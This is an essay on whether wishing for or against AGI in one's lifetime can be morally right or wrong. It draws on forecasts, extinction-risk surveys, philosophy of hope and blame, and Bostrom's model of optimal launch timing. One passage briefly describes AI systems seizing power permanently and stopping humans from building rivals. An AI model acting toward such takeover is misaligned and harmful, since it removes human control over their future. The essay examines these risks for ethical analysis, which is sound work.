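# The ethics of wishing for or against AGI in one's own lifetime

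## What is being wished for, and what is at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people hope it will arrive in their lifetime, often because they think it could cure disease and ageing. Others hope it will not, because it might kill everyone or leave people with no say over their own future. The ethical questions are whether a person can be right or wrong to hold such wishes, and what follows, if anything, for what companies, governments and the wishers themselves should do. Most of the relevant ideas are older than the technology and come from philosophical work on hope, risk, consent, and how much the lives of future people count.

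People tend to approach the question by asking what they themselves hope for. In 2024 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, asked whether he hoped for AGI in his lifetime and answered no. He added that nobody was asking permission, a separate complaint that he could have made even if he had answered yes.

### AGI and superintelligence

The physicist and writer Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, counts a system as AGI if it can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Nielsen leaves out tasks where people are already near the ceiling. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses.)

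The difference matters because people who say they wish for AGI often want something that only superintelligence seems likely to supply. A machine as good as a competent doctor would be valuable, but no competent doctor knows how to stop ageing. Still, it is hard to wish for AGI and superintelligence separately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first and warn that an AGI able to automate AI research could greatly shorten the time to superintelligence.

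Some researchers think that AGI is already here. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI existed, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained human. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence existed. The poll was small and online, so the percentages are rough. But if those 22.3% are right, AGI has arrived and people still age, which suggests that those who wished for AGI wanted something more than the poll's definition describes.

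The probability of catastrophe here means the chance that launching AGI or superintelligence kills everyone. Many published figures measure something broader or narrower, and the differences are large.

### The hopes and the fears

People who wish for AGI hope for cures, longer lives and abundance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives some figures for these hopes, based on a survey from the summer of 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Life expectancy in the United States, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Yearly growth in rich economies, about 2% for the past two decades, would reach 5% in 2050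 with rapid progress. The experts expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat in either case, and many doubted that new drugs would do much for the sick in poor countries, where weak health systems and poverty keep deaths high. Ten more years of life would be a large gain, but anyone who hopes to live for centuries is hoping for an outcome well beyond the median forecast.

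One fear is extinction. Scher and colleagues describe AI systems capable enough to take power from humanity permanently. People might then die because the systems act to stop humans from building rivals, or as a side effect of goals that don't include human survival. People could also survive but lose control of society. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer warned in November 2026 against a "handover" of society to AI. Others fear losing work, which gives many people both an income and a reason to get up, and some of the institute's forecasters wrote of a "crisis in human purpose". The loss of a familiar world is the hardest to quantify. Someone who has trained for a career, or who hopes to raise children in a world much like the present one, could see those plans end even if AGI harms nobody.

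Anyone who wishes for the benefits of AGI may have to accept its dangers too. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that with powerful techniques "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, since a doomsday cult could give it orders. He worries about how much power such a system gives to whoever or whatever directs it.

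Wishing for AGI can mean two things. One is wishing that AGI arrives and goes well. Hardly anyone would object to that, and the LessWrong writer could probably share the wish. The other is wishing that AGI arrives, whatever the real odds of it going well, and people disagree about that. A wish against AGI can likewise be a wish to avoid only the danger or a wish that AGI never comes. The second means giving up the cures as well, including cures for people who badly want them.

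### What "in one's lifetime" comes to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a cautious date. The median expert put the chance that most of the institute's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists at 80%. Assuming this happens at some point, the median expert gave 2050 as the year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median year of 2047.

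The definition behind these dates is demanding. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat the best lawyers and programmers but only matched an average architect would not count. The dates are also conditional. If one person held all the median expert's figures at once, they would put the unconditional chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. AGI would then become more likely than not sometime between those years, later than the headline date.

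Some commentators expect much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post from November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi gives a little under a one-half chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. This milestone is narrower than the institute's AGI, though he treats it as a form of superintelligence.

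With 2028 as the fast date, people who are 20, 50 and 80 in 2026 would have reached these ages:

| Age in 2026 | In 2028 (fast forecast) | In 2039 (experts' 25% date) | In 2050 (experts' median) | In 2065 (experts' 75% date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 59 |
| 50 | 52 | 63 | 74 | 89 |
| 80 | 82 | 93 | 104 | 119 |

The 20-year-old can expect to see AGI on any of these dates, so for her the interesting question is what it will do. For the 80-year-old everything hangs on which forecast is right. The 50-year-old is in an awkward position, because 74 is a common enough age to reach but leaves little time for AGI to turn into treatments. And treatments may be slow. The extra decade of life expectancy that the institute's experts foresee is for 2100, when the 20-year-old would be 94. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how such waiting trades off against the risk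 of dying from AGI itself.)

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but not all the way to 2028, because AI could beat short-term predictions and still take many years to outperform top professionals in every occupation.

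The wording of the question also changes the answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which collected its data in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The surveyors do not know why the gap is so wide. An earlier survey also had a gap, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts at more than 69 years. A person who says "in my lifetime" may be relying on a forecast that would have fallen after her death if the question had been worded differently.

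### How likely the worst case is

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

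Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined an earlier round because many of its questions took the existential-risk point of view for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the median is too high. The surveyors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, and it is hard to say whether that raises or lowers the result.

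The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a different event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The 10% figure matches the AI Impacts median partly by accident, because the two questions cover different outcomes. The institute's event includes disasters that most people would survive, so a forecaster should give a lower probability to everyone dying in one. The AI Impacts question includes futures in which people lose control but nobody dies.

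Some individual researchers give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% for extinction, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

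The estimates range from 2% to 70%, a factor of 35. Some of that spread comes from different events, dates and conditions, but careful definitions are unlikely to remove the rest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) states that human judgments "diverge widely" and reports, in its title, the result of putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. This result probably adds little independent evidence, since such models learn from text that repeats the human estimates.

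These numbers can also mislead someone deciding what to wish for, because they combine the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, will report a 10% risk. So will someone who is sure AGI is coming and thinks it 10% likely to kill everyone. For someone wishing for AGI to arrive, the relevant risk is the risk if it does, which is five times higher by the first person's estimate than by the second's.

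### Why this is a moral question

Wishing for AGI raises a moral question for two reasons. The first is that the outcome is uncertain, as the numbers above show. If AGI were sure to cure disease and hurt nobody, wishing for it would be like wishing for a good harvest, whereas if it were sure to kill everyone, wishing for it would mean wishing for everyone's death. Since neither outcome is certain, the wisher wants a gamble to go ahead, and may want it very much while sincerely hoping that nobody is harmed.

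The other reason is that no individual can decline the risk. A patient who takes an experimental drug risks her own life, and her neighbour can refuse the same drug, but AGI would put him at risk whatever he chose, which is why consent becomes such a problem. Equally, if the world stops building AGI, a patient who would gladly have taken the gamble cannot have a private one. So a wish about AGI in one's own lifetime is unavoidably also a wish about what happens to other people.

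On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. In the debate about when to build AGI, this means counting only people who already exist. A long delay can then be very bad, because many people now alive would die before any cures came.

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count when we rank outcomes. Extinction would then be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now on Earth, so delaying AGI can be justified if it makes extinction even slightly less likely, even if many people miss out on cures as a result.

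Suppose that a woman of 80 with a failing heart wishes for AGI by 2028. Whether the wish serves her depends on whether AGI, at its real level of risk, offers her a better prospect than she has without it. Whether the wish counts morally is a separate question. A government deciding how fast AI should advance might have to give weight to her health but not to the mere fact that she wants AGI. Neither answer settles whether anyone can criticise her for the wish, since it could be callous towards her grandchildren even if it serves her well, or entirely forgivable even if it serves her badly. A further question is what she, or anyone else, may do to fulfil it. She may surely talk about it and vote on it, but it is much less clear that she may give money to a company that skips its safety tests to meet her date.

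A man of 30 who wishes that AGI will never come faces the same four questions. He may be wrong about what would be good for him. His wish may or may not give anyone else a reason to hold back. The woman of 80 could reproach him for wishing away her best chance. He is entitled to campaign for a ban, but that does not entitle him to set fire to a data centre.

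## Can a wish be right or wrong?

The woman of 80 could defend her wish by saying that AGI will arrive on the same day whether or not she longs for it. The man of 30 could defend his wish that it never comes in the same way. This defence covers only wishing, and people often say "I wish" when they mean something more.

### Wishing, hoping and their neighbours

To wish for an outcome is to want it, whether or not one thinks it possible. A widower may wish that AGI had come in time to save his wife. He cannot hope for that, because one can only hope for an outcome that is still open, but he can hope that AGI arrives before his daughter develops the same disease. To prefer an outcome is to rank it above another, so someone who would like no AGI at all may still prefer it in 2060 to 2030. To expect an outcome is only to believe it will happen, so a campaigner for a ban can expect AGI by 2030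 and dread it. To endorse something is to support it on reflection, as a minister might endorse a treaty that halts AGI while privately longing for the cures AGI might bring. An engineer who joins a company to build AGI intends to bring it about.

Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, gives an example of hoping for something without endorsing it. He had applied for a fellowship at a prestigious university and knew it was the sensible choice, but he could only picture himself writing by a woodstove in a snowed-in cabin in Montana. He concludes that a person may hope for something that only part of them wants. The minister is in much the same position, and it would be unfair to treat her longing as her real opinion of the treaty.

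### What hope adds to wanting

On the standard account, hoping for an outcome means wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two versions from the 1960s, by R. S. Downie and J. P. Day. For Day, the hoper need only give the outcome some probability, "however small". So a person who puts the chance of AGI in her lifetime at one in a thousand can still hope for it.

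The account of hope as wanting plus believing has trouble explaining why one person can hope while another despairs when both want a thing equally and agree on the odds. It also does not seem to explain how hope keeps people going when the odds are bad.

*The value of hope* (Bovens, 1999) added mental imagery to the account of hope. In a later chapter, Bovens describes a fan of the singer Lana Del Rey who would gladly see her perform and knows that she might come to town, but hardly ever thinks about it. He says that this fan is not hoping, because to hope, the fan would have to spend some time picturing the songs and the stage. By the same standard, many people who would welcome AGI don't hope for it, since they rarely think about it. Critics reply that people in despair can picture what they want just as vividly.

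Stonestreet's *How We Hope*, a review of Adrienne Martin's book of the same name, describes a different amendment. Martin imagines two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. They want the cure equally and accept the same odds, but Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the slim chance of a cure. Martin's explanation is that Bess also takes the 1% as good enough to license hopeful activities, such as planning and daydreaming, and treats her desire as a reason to engage in them. Stonestreet doubts that this fits someone who says "I can't help hoping", because on Martin's account the desire is the only part of hope that a person cannot help.

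Martin also thinks reason requires the probability to fit the evidence and the licence to serve the hoper's other ends, but places no requirement on the desire. We could therefore ask someone who hopes for AGI why she thinks it will come by 2030, or whether she ought to stop paying into her pension because of that hope. She would not have to give reasons for wanting AGI, though this leaves open whether she must defend the desire morally.

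According to the encyclopedia, Bovens argued in his early paper that hope can be valuable even when it brings nothing about, partly because thinking about another person's well-being is part of loving them. A man who hopes that AGI will cure his sister does nothing for her illness by hoping, but his hope is still a good thing about him. If a hope that has no effect can be good in this way, other such hopes can probably be bad.

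### The argument that an idle wish cannot be wrong

Set out in steps, the defence of the woman of 80 goes like this:

1. People are open to moral judgement only for what they do voluntarily or for what affects others.
2. A private wish is not voluntary.
3. A private wish affects nobody else.
4. So nobody is open to moral judgement for a private wish.

The argument is valid, and its easiest premise to accept is that wishes aren't voluntary. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, counts something as within a person's voluntary control when she would do it right away if and only if she fully tried. Wanting fails this test, unlike standing up, because a person who decides to stop wanting AGI will probably still want it a few hours later.

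She has some indirect control over the wish, since she could read different books or spend less time with people who talk about living for ever. Some philosophers therefore hold her responsible for it only so far as her earlier choices produced it. Adams thinks this gets the order wrong, because looking for a blameworthy choice keeps leading back to other attitudes. Suppose you realise that you resent someone who made great sacrifices for you. You may find earlier acts that fed the resentment, but you probably acted that way because you were already ungrateful. You may also have failed to notice the ingratitude because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, which is another involuntary fault.

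The premise that a wish affects nobody is less secure. One person's longing will not change when AGI arrives, but it may have more immediate effects. Swenson (2023) argues in *Risky Thoughts* that some thoughts create an unacceptably high risk of bad outcomes. Adams points to contempt that shows in a person's face without his knowing it. A safety tester who longs for a launch poses a greater risk than a retired teacher with the same longing, because the tester's wish may bias how she reads an ambiguous result. Still, a wish that never shows or influences what a person does, perhaps a hermit's, affects nobody. In that case, the argument depends on the claim that only voluntary or harmful things are open to judgement.

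In *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, Crisp quotes Aristotle, who tied praise and blame to what is voluntary, and Bernard Williams, who thought the idea of the voluntary "essentially superficial". Adams sides with Williams. In his view, if I am furious with you for no good reason and hide it perfectly, my restraint is to my credit, but the anger is still a fault. He thinks ethics is partly about what we are for and against in our hearts, even when we can do little about it.

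Angela Smith gives a reason why attitudes, unlike headaches, might be open to moral assessment. Her dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a mental state is ours, in the sense that matters for such assessment, if it is connected to our judgements and values so that others could in principle ask us to justify it. Her article *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) discusses a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend may fairly feel hurt, because what we remember tends to reflect what we care about. Wishes for AGI seem to pass Smith's test easily. Someone asked why they want AGI so soon could sensibly answer that their husband has Parkinson's, whereas nobody could justify having a headache in that way.

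Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) goes further and argues that attitudes have value of their own. It is good to love a good thing for itself and to hate an evil thing, and it is evil to love an evil thing. The hermit who wishes that nobody had dementia is better for wishing it, and a hermit who wished dementia on everyone would be worse. Hurka also thinks we should care about things in proportion to their value, so caring far more about a small good than a great one is a fault.

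A defender of the argument can accept nearly all of this, because Hurka shows at most that a wish can be good or bad, and the defender claimed only that a wish could not be *wrong*.

### The best defence, and how much it saves

The philosopher George Sher has developed that reply. Director (2022) describes it in *The Sheriff in Our Minds* before arguing against it. Sher calls the mind a "morality-free zone" in which no thought is forbidden or required. He allows that a thought may reflect badly on someone's character and that intentions matter in judging what people do, but he claims that a purely private thought never breaks a moral rule.

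He argues partly that rules about thoughts would have no clear limits. A rule against shooting you covers conduct from the pull of the trigger to the bullet's arrival. A rule against thinking of shooting you would also require me to avoid whatever might lead to the thought, such as dwelling on how you wronged me. Similarly, a rule against wishing for AGI when it would put other people at risk might require a sick woman to avoid thinking about cures, or even about her illness.

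Director replies that actions spread in the same way. If Smith knows that driving down Jones's street will send him into a murderous rage, he ought to take another road. This reply seems to me only half successful, because there is usually another road, but a sick woman can't avoid her illness. Director's better answer is that the fault lies in endorsing a bad idea, not in having it cross one's mind. The woman may then imagine AGI at any level of risk, but she is open to criticism if she endorses the thought.

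Sher also argues that the people in our thoughts are only "shadow people", to whom nobody can owe anything. Director responds with the example of Alastair, whose friends constantly fantasise about killing him and stealing his money. They never act on it and he never finds out. Director thinks that Alastair's life still goes worse than the life of a man whose friends think well of him. Perhaps it does, but the example depends on Alastair's desire for his friends to think well of him. Most people have no such desire about what strangers privately wish for AGI, so it seems implausible that the woman of 80 harms them all by wishing.

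Sher's position is most appealing for the freedom it protects, since people would be miserable if they had to answer for every dark thought. But Adams preserves most of that freedom. He thinks that states and even clubs may rightly punish only voluntary conduct. He also thinks that whether someone may voice a reproach depends on her relationship to the other person and her stake in the matter, and that it is merciless to keep reproaching a person who is already struggling with a bad wish.

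Adams also holds people answerable for a wish only if they are responding to information rich enough for a fair appreciation of what they want. Someone who has heard only that AGI will cure cancer is hardly callous for wanting it tomorrow, but someone who has read estimates of the risk of catastrophe has less excuse. Levy, who criticizes views like Smith's, notes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that even these views exempt conduct that does not reflect where a person stands, such as that produced by some transient mental illnesses. The same exemption should cover a patient who, in the worst week of her pain, wants AGI whatever the consequences.

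The remaining disagreement between the two sides is narrow. Sher would say that a callous wish for AGI breaks no rule but may show a bad character. Adams thinks that holding a poor opinion of someone's motives is already a form of unspoken blame. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) likewise argues against David Shoemaker's view that ordinary moral practice contains three separate kinds of responsibility. Sher may well be right that a private wish violates nobody's rights. But a woman who is told "you've done nothing wrong, though that is a heartless thing to want" will rightly still feel blamed.

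### A donor heart and an inheritance

Adams suggests that it is generally blameworthy to want, for its own sake, something intrinsically bad, such as another person's suffering, but not to want something that merely happens to be bad on a particular occasion. For example, a person might wake up wanting to go to the beach on a day when she has a duty to be at work. Her desire is innocent, though she ought not to act on it.

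Consider a patient who hopes that a donor heart becomes available this month. The heart will come from someone who has died, yet few people would reproach her. Now consider an heir who hopes that his aunt dies this month so that he can have her house. Most people would think worse of him, even if he visits her every Sunday and does nothing to hasten her death. But he doesn't want her death for its own sake either. He would be delighted if she gave him the house and moved to Spain, just as the patient would be delighted with a reliable mechanical heart. So Adams's suggestion does not separate the two cases. (He says himself that there may be other grounds for blame.)

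We can distinguish the outcome a person wants from its cause and from the side effects the person accepts. The heir wants the house. His aunt's death is the cause, and because he wants to get the house through her death, he wants the death as a means. His cousins' grief is a side effect, because he would still get the house if they didn't grieve, and he might even be relieved.

The patient also benefits from a death, but she need not want anyone to die. People will die in accidents this month whatever she hopes, and she can simply hope that one of them is a match and agreed to donate. That hope could come true without any extra deaths. If she began to hope for icy roads, she would be much closer to the heir, who hopes his aunt will die sooner than she otherwise would.

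Bovens discusses a case between them. The Japanese novelist Minae Mizumura drew on her own life to write about a daughter worn out by caring for her ailing mother. The novel's original subtitle was "Mom, when are you ever going to die?" Bovens finds it disingenuous to say that the daughter hopes only to be free of the caring, because the life she pictures is so plainly one in which her mother is dead.

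If he is right, the daughter hopes for a death as a means, just as the heir does. I doubt many people would judge them alike. The heir wants a house, while the daughter wants her own life back after giving up much of it, and perhaps only part of her wants it if it requires a death. Hurka's point about proportion explains some of the difference. The heir cares too much about property and too little about his aunt, and we would probably think better of him if he needed the money for his child's operation. So to judge a wish, we have to consider both the role the death plays in it and what the wisher would gain.

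### Six wishes about AGI

Wishes about AGI vary in the same way, and the wishes against it match the wishes for it quite closely:

| | For AGI | Against AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No price to pay | AGI soon, and safe | No AGI, and the same cures by another route |
| Unconditional | AGI soon, whatever the risk | No AGI ever, whatever it could cure |
| Conditional | AGI soon, if the probability of catastrophe is below 1% | No AGI while the probability of catastrophe is 1% or more |

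Wishing for good things is innocent when the wish doesn't accept any harm in exchange, and on Hurka's view it makes the person slightly better. Such wishes are also easy to profess. A woman may sincerely say that she wants only safe AGI, yet feel nothing but joy when she hears that a company will launch AGI next week with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Her reaction is better evidence of what she wants than her description of it. Adams would add that failing to notice this about herself is no excuse.

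Someone who wants AGI "whatever the risk" because it might cure her seldom means this literally. If the risk were 100%, she would die with everyone else before any cure arrived, so she must have some limit, even if she has never put a figure on it. Her wish also differs from the heir's because her cure doesn't depend on everyone dying, which would prevent it. She is like someone racing to hospital with other people's children in the car. The driver doesn't want a crash, but we would criticise her for caring too little about the children. Adams lists the "lack of a hearty concern" for other people's welfare among the involuntary sins, alongside hatred and malice.

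The same criticism applies to someone who wants AGI never to be built, whatever it could cure. He wants nobody to die of malaria, but his stated view implies that no number of malaria deaths would change his mind. If he means only that he thinks the danger is greater than any likely benefit, he has weighed the deaths but expressed himself badly.

A conditional wish is like a bet on a race, which nobody loses if the race is cancelled. A woman who wants AGI only if the risk is below 1% hasn't been denied what she wanted if the risk is 5% and nobody builds it. But if she wants AGI to be safe and soon, her wish is unfulfilled whenever AGI doesn't come.

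The two conditional wishes in the table are nearly the same. At a risk of 5%, he wants AGI stopped and she has no wish for it to go ahead. At 0.5%, she wants it and he has no objection on grounds of catastrophe. They could probably sign the same petition, and any disagreement will mostly be about how large the risk is.

A conditional wish can still be wrong if it allows too much risk. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A person who sets her limit at 50% isn't much more considerate than someone who sets no limit. She must also be willing to give up the wish if the risk exceeds her limit. If her estimate always turns out to be just under it, she is probably fooling herself. Fear can distort an estimate too, and someone who puts the risk at 90% out of terror is no better placed than someone who puts it at 0.9% because she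 can't bear to wait. Adams, following James Wallace, thinks that overestimating a danger out of excessive fear can be a fault.

Some wishes about AGI resemble the heir's. A campaigner might hope for an AI accident that kills a few thousand people because it would frighten governments into a ban. He wants those deaths as a means, though to a far more important end than a house. A forecaster who has predicted disaster for years might feel slightly disappointed whenever things go well, like the rabbi in Bovens's story who, when a farmer's sick goat dies, regrets only that he had so much more good advice to give. Enthusiasts can have similar wishes, such as wanting AGI soon partly for the pleasure of seeing smug lawyers lose their jobs.

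### Does wishing AGI away mean wishing for the deaths it might have prevented?

A dying man who longs for AGI might tell an opponent, "You are wishing for my death." The accusation has some force, since some people could die without AGI who would have lived with it. The experts forecast fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. They did not compare AGI with no AGI, and that difference could be larger or smaller.

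Someone who hopes for a world without AGI accepts the deaths in it as a side effect, which is different from wishing for them. Bovens argues that the daughter can't hope for freedom without hoping for her mother's death. This doesn't support the dying man, because the mother's death is what would set her daughter free, whereas no patient's death would make anyone safer from AGI. If a chemist cured the dying man tomorrow with no help from AI, an opponent of AGI could celebrate with him and go on opposing it.

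The opponent is still responsible for accepting any extra deaths. Unlike the patient waiting for a heart, he wants something that may well involve such deaths, and he cannot claim to have overlooked them once the dying man has pointed them out. The dying man is in the same position, because he accepts a chance that everyone, including the opponent, will die. If accepting a side effect were the same as wishing for it, he would be wishing for that chance, which he would surely deny.

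So each can fairly ask the other what he wants that would justify the harm to him. An opponent who fears that AGI will kill everyone has a serious answer, provided he has made some effort to estimate the odds. A newly qualified translator who wants AGI stopped so that his training won't go to waste has a much weaker one. He deserves more sympathy than the heir, because he would be losing something he worked for, but he would find it hard to give that reason to the dying man.

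## What AGI could do to one's own life expectancy

The dying man who accuses an opponent of wishing for his death assumes that AGI would improve his chances. That depends on how likely AGI is to kill him, how long he would live without it, and how much its cures could help him. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that people now alive stand to gain from AGI soon. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, leaves future generations for another paper, and doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

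Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who could have a dangerous operation. He thinks this comparison suits AGI better than Russian roulette does. Without the operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation makes her far more likely to die that day, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on her attitude to risk, how much she values later years, and whether a better surgeon may come along. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects the rest of us to die within decades if nothing changes.

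Comparing the launch of superintelligence to surgery works very well for a woman of 80 with a failing heart. It works less well for a man of 30, because his "illness", ageing, probably won't kill him for another fifty years, and few surgeons would hurry to operate. There are also no earlier launches from which to estimate the risk, as surgeons can from earlier operations.

### Where the 97% comes from

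Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, people would have 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

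This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at about 0.07% permanently. A person with the same chance of dying every year lives, on average, for 1 divided by that chance, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. Half of these people would die before 1,000. The calculation assumes that medicine has abolished ageing, so it is not evidence that medicine can. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, Bostrom said in November 2026 that the figure may be "a quite conservative lower bound", but neither his paper nor the interview offered clinical evidence.

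The threshold is much lower if the gain is smaller. If AGI added only 20 years to the life of someone with 40 years left, Bostrom's threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If AGI added only the decade that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect from rapid AI progress, launching it would lengthen that person's life on average only if the risk were below 20%. Many people who worry about AGI think the risk is higher than that.

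Some readers thought Bostrom would accept the 97% risk. One pointed out that the same arithmetic favours killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% then get 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would find horrible. Bostrom replied that the 97% is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under his assumptions, not one he meant as acceptable. The simple model ignores, for example, how the gains are shared and whether later years are worth less.

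The reply is fair, but it also means the 97% does very little to justify wishing for AGI now. A gamble with a 96% chance of death this year and a 4% chance of 1,400 years raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone with 40 good years ahead would take it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's later models, some of which favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. He also objects that the models leave out most of what people care about, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

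### How long a self-interested person should wait

People don't have to choose between now and never. If safety research makes AGI less dangerous every year, waiting improves the odds, but some of those who wait will die before the launch. Bostrom finds the wait that gives the highest life expectancy with this formula:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best wait, in years.
- p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
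- r is the rate at which that probability falls. For a fall of 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate without AGI, which is 1 divided by the years a person has left. For 40 years it is 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

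Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. For someone with 40 years left, waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about 5 percentage points. She also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but she would lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which at this stage is half the time. The loss is therefore about 1.25 points, so she should wait. As the risk shrinks, each 10% fall takes fewer points off it, and dying before the launch means missing a better chance of a long life. The gain and loss balance after about 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 19%. Her life expectancy today is about 910 years if she waits that long and 700 if the launch is immediate.

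A man of 30 with 50 years left should want AGI launched in about 11.2 years. A woman of 80 with nine years left should want it launched immediately, because her one-in-nine chance of dying each year slightly outweighs what she would gain from more safety research. These are our own calculations, as are the other worked figures here that we don't credit to Bostrom. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AGI, think only of themselves, and still want launch dates 11 years apart. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, though he notes that an old person may want a later one for a grandchild's sake.

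The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait for someone with 40 years left is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because little danger is left by then. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero, since she would probably die before waiting did her much good. At a starting risk of 5% or less, she should seldom wait more than a few months.

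A serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes a person's chance of dying is the same every year. It would give a 20-year-old woman with 60 years left a yearly death rate of 1.7%, about 24 times the 0.07% that Bostrom himself uses for healthy people of her age. Her actual death rate is already as low as the one AGI might give her, so she loses no life expectancy by waiting for AGI until her rate starts to climb.

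The error is large for the world as a whole. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, but the actual figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Using the real rate of about 0.8% in the formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. Twenty years is too high an estimate, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but 9.4 is almost certainly too low. Even the woman of 80 might gain from a short wait, because if her risk of dying rises every year and she has nine years left on average, her risk this year must be lower than one in nine.

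### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom next adds three considerations, each on top of the last. The results below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for someone with 40 years left to live and a starting risk of 50%.

| Added at each step | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: years of life only | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now | Launch now |
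| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years | Never launch |
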